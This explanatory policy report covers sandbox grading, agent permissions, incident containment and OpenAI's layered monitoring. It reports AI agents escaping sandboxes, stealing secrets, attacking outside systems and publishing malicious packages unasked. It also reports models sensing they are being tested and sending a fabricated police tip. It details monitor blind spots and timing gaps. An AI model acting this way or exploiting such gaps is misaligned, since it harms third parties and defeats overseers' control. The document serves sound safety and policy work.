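In June 2026, before its own tests went wrong, UK AISI published an Engineering Playbook, an open guide to building test systems. The playbook recommended matching containment to the risk of the work. The institute's engineers had also used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, an exercise it described on 7 July.

Neither prevented the incident later that month, because the institute had chosen to have an open internet connection, and a search for faults would not have identified it as one. Attacking a barrier shows whether it holds, but not whether another barrier should have been built. Determining that requires the kind of risk assessment that the US agencies now recommend.

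On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained. On 12 October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices the institute considers most urgent, and how it intends to develop them with industry and others.

The US and UK documents appeared four days apart and have equally little legal force. The US agencies published practices that developers could adopt immediately, while UK AISI announced a programme to develop such practices. UK AISI's advantage is that it has already tested some of the barriers itself. In March it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

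### Grading a sandbox

None of these documents gives a developer or a regulator a way to compare one sandbox with another. The word "sandbox" covers several technologies, which *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) sorts into four classes: ordinary virtual machines, containers, gVisor and microVMs. Containers separate programs that share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. gVisor places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. These classes describe only how a sandbox separates the agent from its host, so two sandboxes built on the same microVM can differ completely in the network traffic they allow.

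*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* covers more, dividing a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, computing resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records of what the agent did. A developer known online as georgebuilds published it in March 2026 as a first version for community review. It grades the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. The examples below, from Shared Context's copy of the scoring rules, show the scale for the network layer.

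| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent can contact any address |
| 1 | The program inside can ignore the control | A setting asks programs to send their traffic through a filter |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the control, and the operator can change it | The system redirects all traffic through a filter |
| 3 | The operating-system kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A filter in the kernel rejects forbidden connections |
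| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | The machine has no network device |

Grade 1 covers a common mistake, which is a filter that programs can bypass by opening a direct connection. Such a filter gets a 1 however sophisticated it is, because it works only for programs that connect through it. At the other end of the scale, a sandbox that keeps passwords outside gets a 4 for credentials.

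Two hypothetical sandboxes illustrate how the grades can be used and misused. Sandbox A runs each agent in a microVM but leaves the network open. Sandbox B uses cheaper technology throughout.

| Layer | Sandbox A | Sandbox B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from host | 4 (microVM) | 3 (container with kernel restrictions) |
| Resource limits | 4 (fixed share of the hardware) | 3 (kernel limits) |
| Files | 4 (separate disk) | 3 (only the project folder is visible) |
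| Network | 0 (unrestricted) | 3 (kernel filter with an allowlist) |
| Credentials | 4 (kept outside) | 2 (only approved ones passed in) |
| Control of actions | 2 (rules engine) | 2 (rules engine) |
| Records | 3 (full telemetry) | 2 (log of commands) |
| Average | 21 ÷ 7 = 3.0 | 18 ÷ 7 = 2.6 |
| Lowest grade | 0 | 2 |

Sandbox A has the better average but is the more dangerous place to test a capable agent. An agent inside it can send its whole workspace to any address and attack any system on the internet, and the microVM doesn't prevent either. UK AISI's July tests had the same basic weakness because the network was open, although the virtual machines held. An agent needs only one way out, but the average obscures this problem because six respectable grades offset a zero.

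The taxonomy avoids this by publishing the grades as a row, called a fingerprint, which for Sandbox A is 4/4/4/0/4/2/3. It also links each threat to the layers that must stop it. For data theft, the file, network and credential layers must each score at least 2, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. Sandbox B passes this check and Sandbox A fails. A rule could likewise set a minimum for each layer that matters to a given threat. That would be better than a single minimum for all seven layers, since a weak memory cap is a nuisance, whereas an open network can harm strangers.

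This pattern is common in real products. E2B, a service that runs code for agents, gets the top grade of 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read the secrets it receives. None of the 26 products scored so far covers all seven layers well. The accompanying recommendation is to combine two products and take the higher grade at each layer. This assumes that the combination opens no new gaps, which someone would have to test.

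Each grade also describes a type of mechanism, not how well a company has built it. A virtual machine that relies on the processor's own separation features earns a 4, yet OpenAI's agents escaped from virtual machines. Most of the published scores come from reading documentation. According to the rules, a grade of 3 or more ideally needs hands-on testing, and a preliminary score card is no substitute for a security audit. A benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench could supply part of the evidence from testing, at least for the first layer.

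In the TechRadar article, the chief executive of the software company Coder tried to score OpenAI's environment from public disclosures and mostly failed. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and he found nothing on its files or resource limits. He scored the network at about 2 because a single filter stood between the agents and the outside. He also noted that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and no measure of how quickly an alarm reaches a person, both of which would have mattered in July.

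He was more confident about the cause and argued that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. He is probably right about the July setup, but OpenAI's later tests found new flaws in an environment it had already strengthened, so good configuration may delay such incidents without ruling them out.

Academic work points towards the same kind of disclosure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a claim of isolation is meaningful only if it states the configuration tested, the agent's privileges, the outgoing traffic permitted, and the threat the sandbox is meant to withstand. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) adds that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but that other claims about a system need further evidence. A fingerprint covers much of the configuration, privileges and permitted traffic, but it doesn't cover the threat, and a grade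 of 3 may be enough for a weak model but too little for one that finds unknown flaws by itself.

RAND, a US research institute, has a better-known scale that is easy to confuse with this one. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, ranked by the skill and resources of the attackers a developer can withstand. These levels concern the theft of model weights, so they mainly address people trying to get in, whereas a test sandbox has to stop the model from getting out. A developer could guard its weights against a foreign intelligence service and still run its tests on machines with open internet access. The two concerns overlap when an agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, which is one reason the October guidance gives that channel special attention.

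### Does a sealed test understate what a model can do?

The main objection to strict isolation is that it may make a model look weaker than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, the test proves it has at least that much ability. A failure proves much less, because the model may be incapable or may have lacked something it would have had in the real world.

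A sealed environment produces more failures of the second kind. A human attacker can download a program and look up its manual, but an agent without an internet connection can't do either, so it may fail an exercise that it would have passed online. UK AISI has measured a comparable effect from limits on computing power. When it raised the amount agents could use in its tests, their measured capability changed. The objection is also about safety, because a developer that mistakes such a failure for inability could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

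Isolation can distort a model's behaviour as well as its ability. In April, UK AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out where it is may also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The opposite danger is that a model treats a real environment as a test. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude attacked real companies while repeatedly claiming that it was in a simulation.

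One response is to simulate the network by building practice companies, websites and software registries where the agent can act freely. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a test it published on 28 September. In simulations, the model carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute could observe the kind of conduct that had surprised it in July, this time without affecting a volunteer maintainer. A simulation can also reveal more than a live test, because testers don't have to stop it before the harm is complete.

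However, a simulation's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the real environment. A stored copy of a website can't send a confirmation email, and a simulated company has no employees who become suspicious. *AI Code Sandboxes* cites a 2026 survey of agent security that lists measuring this resemblance as an open challenge. Until it can be measured, testers can't say how much of a low score in a simulated network is due to the simulation.

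The other reply is to grant access in stages. The agent starts in a sealed environment. If it fails because it lacks a tool, the testers copy the tool into the sandbox and run the exercise again. If it needs a live service, they add only that service's address to the allowlist and have someone watch the traffic. They grant wider access last, if at all. The closest real example is OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face attack, when it closed everything and then cleared each workload individually. OpenAI did this to restart its research safely, not to make its tests more realistic, but the same steps would serve both purposes.

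Staged access would have met much of UK AISI's need, since the institute could have supplied most of the tools in advance. A human attacker's working conditions are harder to reproduce, because the attacker can also research the target's staff, open accounts and write to people. The agents used these same abilities against outsiders.

The objection has less force for training than for testing. Training involves far more runs, which give agents more chances to find a leak, and it can reward them for using one. An agent that practises on stored web pages may learn somewhat less, but nobody relies on that run to measure how dangerous it is. The case for some live access is stronger in a final test before release, because a wrong answer there affects everyone who later encounters the model. Even then, the testers should first be able to name the result they could not get from a simulation.

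## Limits on agents in everyday use

A company can isolate an agent during a test but not in everyday use, when the agent needs access to the outside world to be useful. An assistant that books business trips needs the traveller's calendar and email, a way to pay, and the live websites of airlines. It couldn't buy a ticket from the stored web pages on which OpenAI now trains its models. Most of the systems the agent acts on also belong to other companies, so the customer can't isolate them.

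A sandbox protects the user's own computer, but it has no effect on what an agent does with a valid login to someone else's computer. Rules for agents in everyday use therefore rely less on barriers and more on permissions. They cover which accounts an agent may use, what it may do with each, when a person has to agree first, and how someone can revoke its access.

### How permissions contain an agent

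An agent can borrow its user's login, but this has the same drawbacks as the login that OpenAI's agents shared. Agent identity means that the agent has its own account and credentials, which other systems can recognise and refuse separately from the user's. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, summarised companies' filings to NIST on agent security and found that a large group favoured agent identity, including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson. Some of these companies sell identity products and so stand to gain, but the practical argument for agent identity doesn't depend on their support.

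A scoped credential is a token that works only for named actions on named resources, usually for a limited time. An AI agent that books travel might hold one token that lets it read the user's calendar for an hour and another that lets it pay up to a fixed amount. With only these tokens, it cannot delete the user's email, even if it decides to or an attacker persuades it to try.

Some actions, such as payments, deletions and publication, are too risky to permit in advance but too useful to forbid. The harness pauses before each one until a person approves it. The list of such actions should be short, because users of Anthropic's coding agent became less attentive to approval requests as they received more of them.

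Revocation means cancelling a credential so that services stop accepting it, though the agent may keep running. How quickly this takes effect depends on the service. Some services check every token against a central list, while others accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, so a one-hour token can keep working for up to an hour after someone cancels it.

These limits depend on software outside the model to enforce them. In filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, CrowdStrike, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and others argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same result whatever the model writes. Two US policy organisations, FAI and CSET, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Telling an agent in its prompt not to touch the payroll system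 is therefore no substitute for giving it an access token that doesn't work there.

### What the standards ask

The most concrete finished text is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. When an AI system interacts with other systems, the standard requires developers and operators to grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. It also requires operators to log what the system and its users do.

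The wording on human approval is weaker. Developers and operators should build in the capability for human oversight. They shall build and verify technical measures to make that oversight work, but only if they rely on it to control a risk. A company that never relies on human oversight therefore has no firm duty under the standard to add an approval step.

An assessor can test the rule on permissions by comparing what an agent can access with what its functions require, but the company largely defines those functions itself. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformance. ETSI doesn't define "agent", and it sets no maximum lifetime for credentials, no deadline for revoking them and no list of actions that need approval.

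The standard is voluntary for companies, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI presents it as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act. However, Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no linked directive or regulation for its national edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This suggests that following the standard does not yet bring the legal presumption of compliance that some European standards carry.

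NIST has been working on agents for more than a year but is at an earlier stage. In one of its projects, it proposed five control overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of security controls, which NIST derives by tailoring a general baseline. The controls come from SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies have to apply to their systems. According to Digital Health Insights, coding assistants would fall under the single-agent overlay.

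In early December 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that score or forecast). The overlays for agents were still proposals. Federal agencies already have to follow SP 800-53's general control on least privilege, but they have no overlay explaining how to apply it to an agent.

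The other project concerns identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, NIST asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its questions to commenters covered how to identify an agent, authorise it, audit its actions and limit the harm from prompt injection. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes a planned demonstration project. The project's own page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it a potential project whose scope is undecided. Even if it goes ahead, it wouldn't require companies to adopt what it demonstrates.

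*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's summary of the filings on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and that security concerns are holding back adoption. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation and promote standards.

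The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are less helpful for agents in use. As the security vendor's co-founder pointed out in TechRadar, they list four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but omit the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides where to set the limits and checkpoints.

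Two widely used industry documents mainly list threats. The one from OWASP, a volunteer group known for its lists of common software flaws, covers threats to agents, including the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO is a method for identifying what could go wrong at each layer of an agent system. NHI Management Group, an industry site about machine identities, also says that these documents address attacks and risks, while NIST's general guidance sets the control requirements. A threat list helps a company decide what to test, but an auditor can't use it to pass or fail the company.

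| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Whether permissions exceed what the system needs |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Proposed, no draft | Nothing yet |
| NIST work on agent identity | Concept paper | Nothing yet |
| US practices of October 2026 | Published, voluntary, mainly for training and testing | Some measures, such as whether an allowlist exists |
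| Singapore's agentic framework | Published, voluntary | Whether a company keeps to limits it chose itself |
| OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance lists | Published, voluntary | Nothing directly; they name risks and suggest countermeasures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, voluntary, with certification | How the company manages AI, not what an agent may access |

### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

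On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published its account in November as Internal Report 8621. Participants discussed, among other problems, how to contain an agent that is already misbehaving.

When an attacker takes over an office computer, responders usually disconnect it from the network, which cuts off the attacker. ExecutiveGov, citing the workshop account, reported that this may not work with an agent because it can access many tools and connected services. The agent may be running on its vendor's servers, in which case disconnecting the user's laptop doesn't stop it. If it runs on the laptop, it may already have passed a token to a sub-agent elsewhere or scheduled a job that another company's system will run overnight.

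The alternative is to contain the agent by restricting what it may do instead of where it runs. In the abstract for his talk, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the agent-security company Zenity wrote that containment has to operate on "authorization scope rather than network segments". Responders would list every credential the agent holds and cancel or narrow each one at the service that accepts it. They would then find and cancel any credentials the agent had created or passed on. Within minutes, they might revoke the travel agent's permission to make payments but still let it read the calendar, so that the user doesn't lose track of trips already booked.

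This works only if someone knows what the agent could access. The workshop account therefore stresses detailed records of deployed agents, their identities and the outside services they depend on. Without them, responders may cancel the tokens they know about and miss others.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases might leave some in neither. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, listed stopping an agent mid-workflow among the hard choices responders face while other systems depend on the AI. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation at the same workshop, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone starts to use it, because finding out why a system went wrong can take weeks. NHI Management Group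 adds that responders need a narrow emergency authority approved beforehand, because otherwise containment has to wait while people coordinate.

RockCyber, whose newsletter Lambros writes, questions whether revocation is the best tool. In its example, an agent with valid credentials took an action it was permitted to take but shouldn't have. RockCyber would instead check each tool call against a written policy before it runs. It cites a live test in which attackers who tried to trick the model succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a restrictive one.

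That result shows that a strict rule can block the actions it covers, but it doesn't show how much legitimate work the rule also blocked. A policy also has the same weakness as a credential if its author didn't foresee the harmful action. The two controls work better together. A check on tool calls can stop one bad action without disabling the agent, but an agent that obtains a token and contacts the service directly bypasses the check, and then only the service can refuse the request.

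NIST has not made any of this a requirement. Its report summarises what participants said and names containment by authorisation as an area needing more attention. MeriTalk noted that the plans for new guidance have no deadlines.

### A coding agent with one token

Suppose a software company asks an agent to replace an outdated library in one of its 40 code repositories and make sure the tests still pass. The agent works in a sandbox whose allowlist contains two destinations, the service that hosts the company's code and a public registry where programmers download packages. Its one access token belongs to the programmer who started it and works on all 40 repositories.

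| What the agent could do | A narrower arrangement | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change the other 39 repositories | A token for one repository | ETSI: only the permissions needed (required) |
| Merge its own change into the product | A person approves each merge | ETSI: capability for human oversight (recommended); Singapore: approval checkpoints (recommended) |
| Install a malicious package | Only packages the company has reviewed | ETSI: risk assessment of external components (required) |
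| Publish a package to the registry | A read-only copy of the registry | October practices: allowlist and monitored gateway (recommended) |
| Create a key or scheduled job that outlasts the task | No administrative rights | ETSI: only the permissions needed (required); October practices: restrict persistence (recommended) |
| Write harmful code in the right repository | None that leaves the agent able to do its job | None limits it |

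The standards are voluntary, so "required" here means only that a company must do something to claim conformity. The standards deal well with the most obvious fault, which is that the token works on 40 repositories when the task needs one. An assessor who applies ETSI's rule would find this access clearly excessive, and the company could fix it in minutes.

The registry is harder to restrict because the agent has to download packages from it, so it has to be on the allowlist, and some registries accept uploads at the same address. An agent could publish the company's private code there without contacting any forbidden destination. Not giving the agent a registry account may not prevent this, since Claude Mythos 5 opened one for itself before it published its malicious package. A gateway that permits downloads and rejects uploads would close this route. An allowlist alone would leave it open,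 even though it would satisfy part of the October advice.

The last row shows the main gap. To update the library, the agent needs write access to the repository, which also lets it delete a failing test so that the rest pass, or add a security flaw. Granting that access would comply with every document in the table. The remaining safeguard is the person who reviews the merge, and ETSI only recommends making such review possible. ETSI also sets no limit on how many changes an agent may submit in an hour, although a reviewer who receives 200 of them will read each one less carefully.

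In a response to NIST's concept paper, the company Project Navi proposed a design for coding agents in which the agent never holds the token. The design has three separate containers. An untrusted one runs the agent, a hardened broker handles the agent's requests, and a privileged runner has the power to act. The broker would lease individual permissions, and a person would give informed consent where the design calls for human authorisation. In the example, the agent would ask for a merge request and the runner would open it, so the agent would have no token to copy or use on other repositories.

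This is a sound way to separate deciding on an action from carrying it out, and it resembles Claude Cowork, which keeps the user's passwords outside the sandbox. But the broker becomes a target for attack, as OpenAI's package server was. And if the company lets the agent change code in the repository, the broker will pass on a harmful change unless the person approving it notices the harm.

### Who is responsible for which limit

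In the example, the AI company controls the model and the harness. The service that hosts the code decides whether to accept the token, and the customer chose which token to hand over. If the agent damages one of the other 39 repositories, each of the three could have prevented it.

ETSI sorts the parties into roles, and one company can have several. The AI company is a developer. The customer is a system operator because it uses the agent within its own infrastructure, and a data custodian because it controls access to its code. A firm that installs the agent for the customer under contract would also be a system operator. These roles can overlap with those in the EU AI Act, which sets its own duties for each.

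ETSI gives developers and system operators a shared duty to limit permissions but doesn't divide it between them. The AI company could point out that the customer supplied a broad token, and the customer could reply that the company asked for one on the product's set-up page. A similar gap led to the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

The standard is weaker where the boundary passes from one company to another. It requires customers to carry out due diligence on outside providers, but only recommends that they ensure those providers follow the standard. It also recommends that contracts with cloud services support compliance, and that operators obtain assurance that any outside party responsible for a security risk can deal with it. ETSI's scheme gives cloud providers no role of their own, even though revocation may depend entirely on how quickly their systems stop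 accepting a token.

NIST devoted a panel at the May workshop to roles and responsibilities for agents, with speakers from organisations including Hugging Face and the Cloud Security Alliance. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the findings, model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records and the means to fix a fault, and buying through an intermediary can limit what a customer learns during an incident. Participants wanted contracts to cover notification, the preservation of evidence and the right to audit.

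A workable division would make whoever can change a limit responsible for it. The customer would be responsible for which accounts the agent may use and how broad each token is. The AI company would be responsible for requesting only the access its product needs and for providing a harness that waits for approval. The cloud or code-hosting provider would be responsible for refusing a cancelled token within an agreed time. Someone would also have to be on call with the authority to cancel tokens, and the contract should specify who. A government department or a large bank can negotiate such terms. A small company usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, though it can give the agent a narrower token.

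## Monitoring of what models do

Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access that its job requires, so a person or program has to detect the misuse. A rule that only requires developers to monitor their models doesn't guarantee this, because monitoring could mean anything from an employee reading a few logs each week to a program checking every command before it runs. The rule also has to specify what the developer records, who or what reviews the records, how much activity the review covers, how soon an alert must come, who may act on it, and how to protect the monitor from the model.

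The US guidance of October 2026 mentions most of these choices but gives no numbers for them. On 29 October, OpenAI published a description of its monitoring system that includes self-reported figures.

### What to record

NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to begin by defining each agent's security boundary and the actions that are part of its task, as National Law Review explains. This is especially important in cybersecurity tests, where the agent may be assigned to attack a machine. If a record shows an agent scanning a network, the reviewer needs to know which addresses are part of the exercise to interpret it.

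The agencies then recommend monitoring at four levels. Each has blind spots that the others can partly cover.

| Level | What the record contains | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning and outputs | A plan to go outside the task | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Harness | Tool calls and their results | A request for a forbidden file | What a program does after the agent starts it |
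| Host | Running programs and changed files | A script left behind for later | Why the agent left it |
| Network | Connections to other machines | Contact with an unapproved address | The content of encrypted traffic |

The levels are most useful when combined. For example, an agent's reasoning may describe a routine software update while the network log shows a connection to an unknown server. Neither record looks alarming alone, but together they give a reviewer a reason to investigate.

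The agencies also suggest canaries, which are planted markers that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An operator might leave a fake password where the agent has no reason to go and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. False alarms are rare, and the alarm works regardless of what the agent writes in its reasoning. But it catches only an agent that finds the password and tries it, so the operator still has to review the other records.

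### From probes to people

Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents write, so the agencies recommend automated monitors, including some that work in real time. OpenAI's system has four layers. The early layers use little computing power, so they can run on a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how a case moves through them.

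The lowest layer consists of activation probes. A model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it produces. A probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany concerning behaviour. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms.

Whenever the probes flag something, a reviewer model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an investigating agent, which can read the agent's earlier transcripts, check what the test was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, while the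 alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person. This applies the agencies' advice about several levels, but only to cases that an earlier layer has already flagged.

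The probes are the least proven part. OpenAI is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Activity from frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

### How much activity the monitors cover

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scorer grades an agent's attempts at tasks. The company considered these its riskiest activities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But the attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI admits that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

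In August the company made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all other use of GPT-6 Astra with tools after finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the system covered all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered most workloads for somewhat weaker models that were more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

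OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the claim to "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. The July attack began in one of the exceptions. An outsider can't judge the remaining risk without a list of what the system leaves out and why.

Coverage is also expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, with large variation between workloads. A developer could therefore save a lot of money by quietly narrowing its coverage. A rule could limit this by requiring developers to monitor every run in which a model above a stated capability has tools. Requiring a set percentage of coverage would be weaker, because a developer could meet it by monitoring its least risky work.

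### How fast an alert must come

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. By October, high-priority security alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit.

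Both clocks start when the system detects something, which can be later than when the agent does it. On frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn can delay that check, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

With that interval and the August targets, an agent could act just after one check and continue for 90 minutes: 30 until the next check, 30 until the alert and 30 while staff decide. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in five and a half hours. At that average rate, they would have read about 260 in 90 minutes. Faster paging and automatic pauses shorten the delay, but a deadline in a rule should run from the agent's action, because otherwise a slow monitor could still meet it.

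OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence that its system is fast enough. First, it ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from the July incident, and they raised an alert roughly half an hour after the first escape, according to NDTV Profit. In the real incident, the agents didn't break into Hugging Face until over 30 hours later, so OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

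That is plausible, but the company had studied this incident closely while it strengthened the system, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one. The replay also tests only whether the system raises an alert, not whether staff act on it. OpenAI's staff had received warnings in June and early July and still allowed the tests to continue.

The September escape is better evidence, because it happened during a live training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the model had still contacted an outside chatbot.

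Two successes are also too few to establish a detection rate. A monitor that catches only half of such escapes would still catch both of two independent ones a quarter of the time. If the monitors missed another escape, OpenAI may not know it happened.

Other developers have published less about speed, and some cases point to long delays. The security vendor's co-founder wrote in TechRadar that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the company said this went undetected for 72 days. He also wrote that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These figures, like OpenAI's faster times, come mostly from the developers themselves.

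### Who may act on an alert

At OpenAI, some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work while staff investigate. The model that monitors frontier training can also trigger a stop through a central service called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Automatic stops save time but make false alarms more disruptive, because each one interrupts legitimate work before anyone has looked at the evidence.

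NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers' use of its most capable models, but that it doesn't routinely send those customers' flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams.

Alerting the customer makes sense when an agent has strayed from its instructions, since the user knows best what those were. It is much less useful when the user is causing harm. A rule would therefore need to direct alerts about a straying agent to the customer and alerts about misuse to someone the customer doesn't control.

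### Why most alarms are false

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer carries out 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would flag 9 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

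| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 998,990 | About 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 500 hours. If the million runs all happen in one day, the developer needs about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, so these people may start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

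A second reviewer reduces the number of alarms that people have to check. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About eight real alarms and ten false ones remain, which one person could check in about nine hours. But the system now misses two harmful runs in ten instead of one. Layered systems such as OpenAI's face this trade-off at every stage. The first layer has to be very sensitive because a harmful run it misses gets no further review unless it falls into the random sample.

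That sample is too small to reliably catch a harmful run that the first layer misses. In the example, 5% of the unflagged runs is about 50,000 runs, and there is only a one-in-20 chance that the missed harmful run is among them. Over a long period, though, sampling can show whether the first layer is missing a whole type of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's search of its old test records suggests that the invented numbers are plausible. In its first review, six runs involved unauthorised access, or about 43 per million. These were cybersecurity tests, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. In the wider search, the automatic first pass flagged 1.9% of the transcripts but led to no further case as severe as the known four. That share is 19 times the false-alarm rate in the example, though a first pass is supposed to be broad.

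The flags can still be useful in bulk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks them during training to spot emerging behaviour and to decide whether to continue, change or pause training. If a monitor normally raises 1,000 flags per million runs and the number rises to 1,500, something has probably changed, even though most of the flags are false. Someone still has to investigate, because the cause may be harmless, such as a new set of tasks.

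### No standard sets a detection rate

None of the standards and guidance discussed so far specifies what share of harmful runs a monitor must catch. National Law Review's practice-by-practice account of the October guidance includes no detection rate, limit on false alarms or deadline for an alert. ETSI's standard requires logs but sets no detection rate for whatever reads them, and NIST has not yet drafted its control overlays for agents. Two developers could both claim to follow the US guidance on real-time monitoring even if one caught 90% of harmful runs and the other only 10%.

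The absence of a required detection rate is partly understandable, because a useless monitor could meet one. A monitor that flags every run catches 100% of the harmful ones, so the rule would also have to limit false alarms. It would also have to define what counts as one detection. In July about 700 agents joined the same attack, and catching one of them early might have been enough to stop the rest. A monitor that caught only that agent would have a very low detection rate if the rule counted runs, but a perfect one if it counted incidents.

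A monitor's detection rate is also hard to measure, because real cases of misbehaviour are so rare that a developer has to write test cases or have other models produce them. A monitor that catches nine out of ten test cases has an estimated detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%. Even then, the result applies only to misbehaviour that resembles the test cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that rare failures may take a long time to observe.

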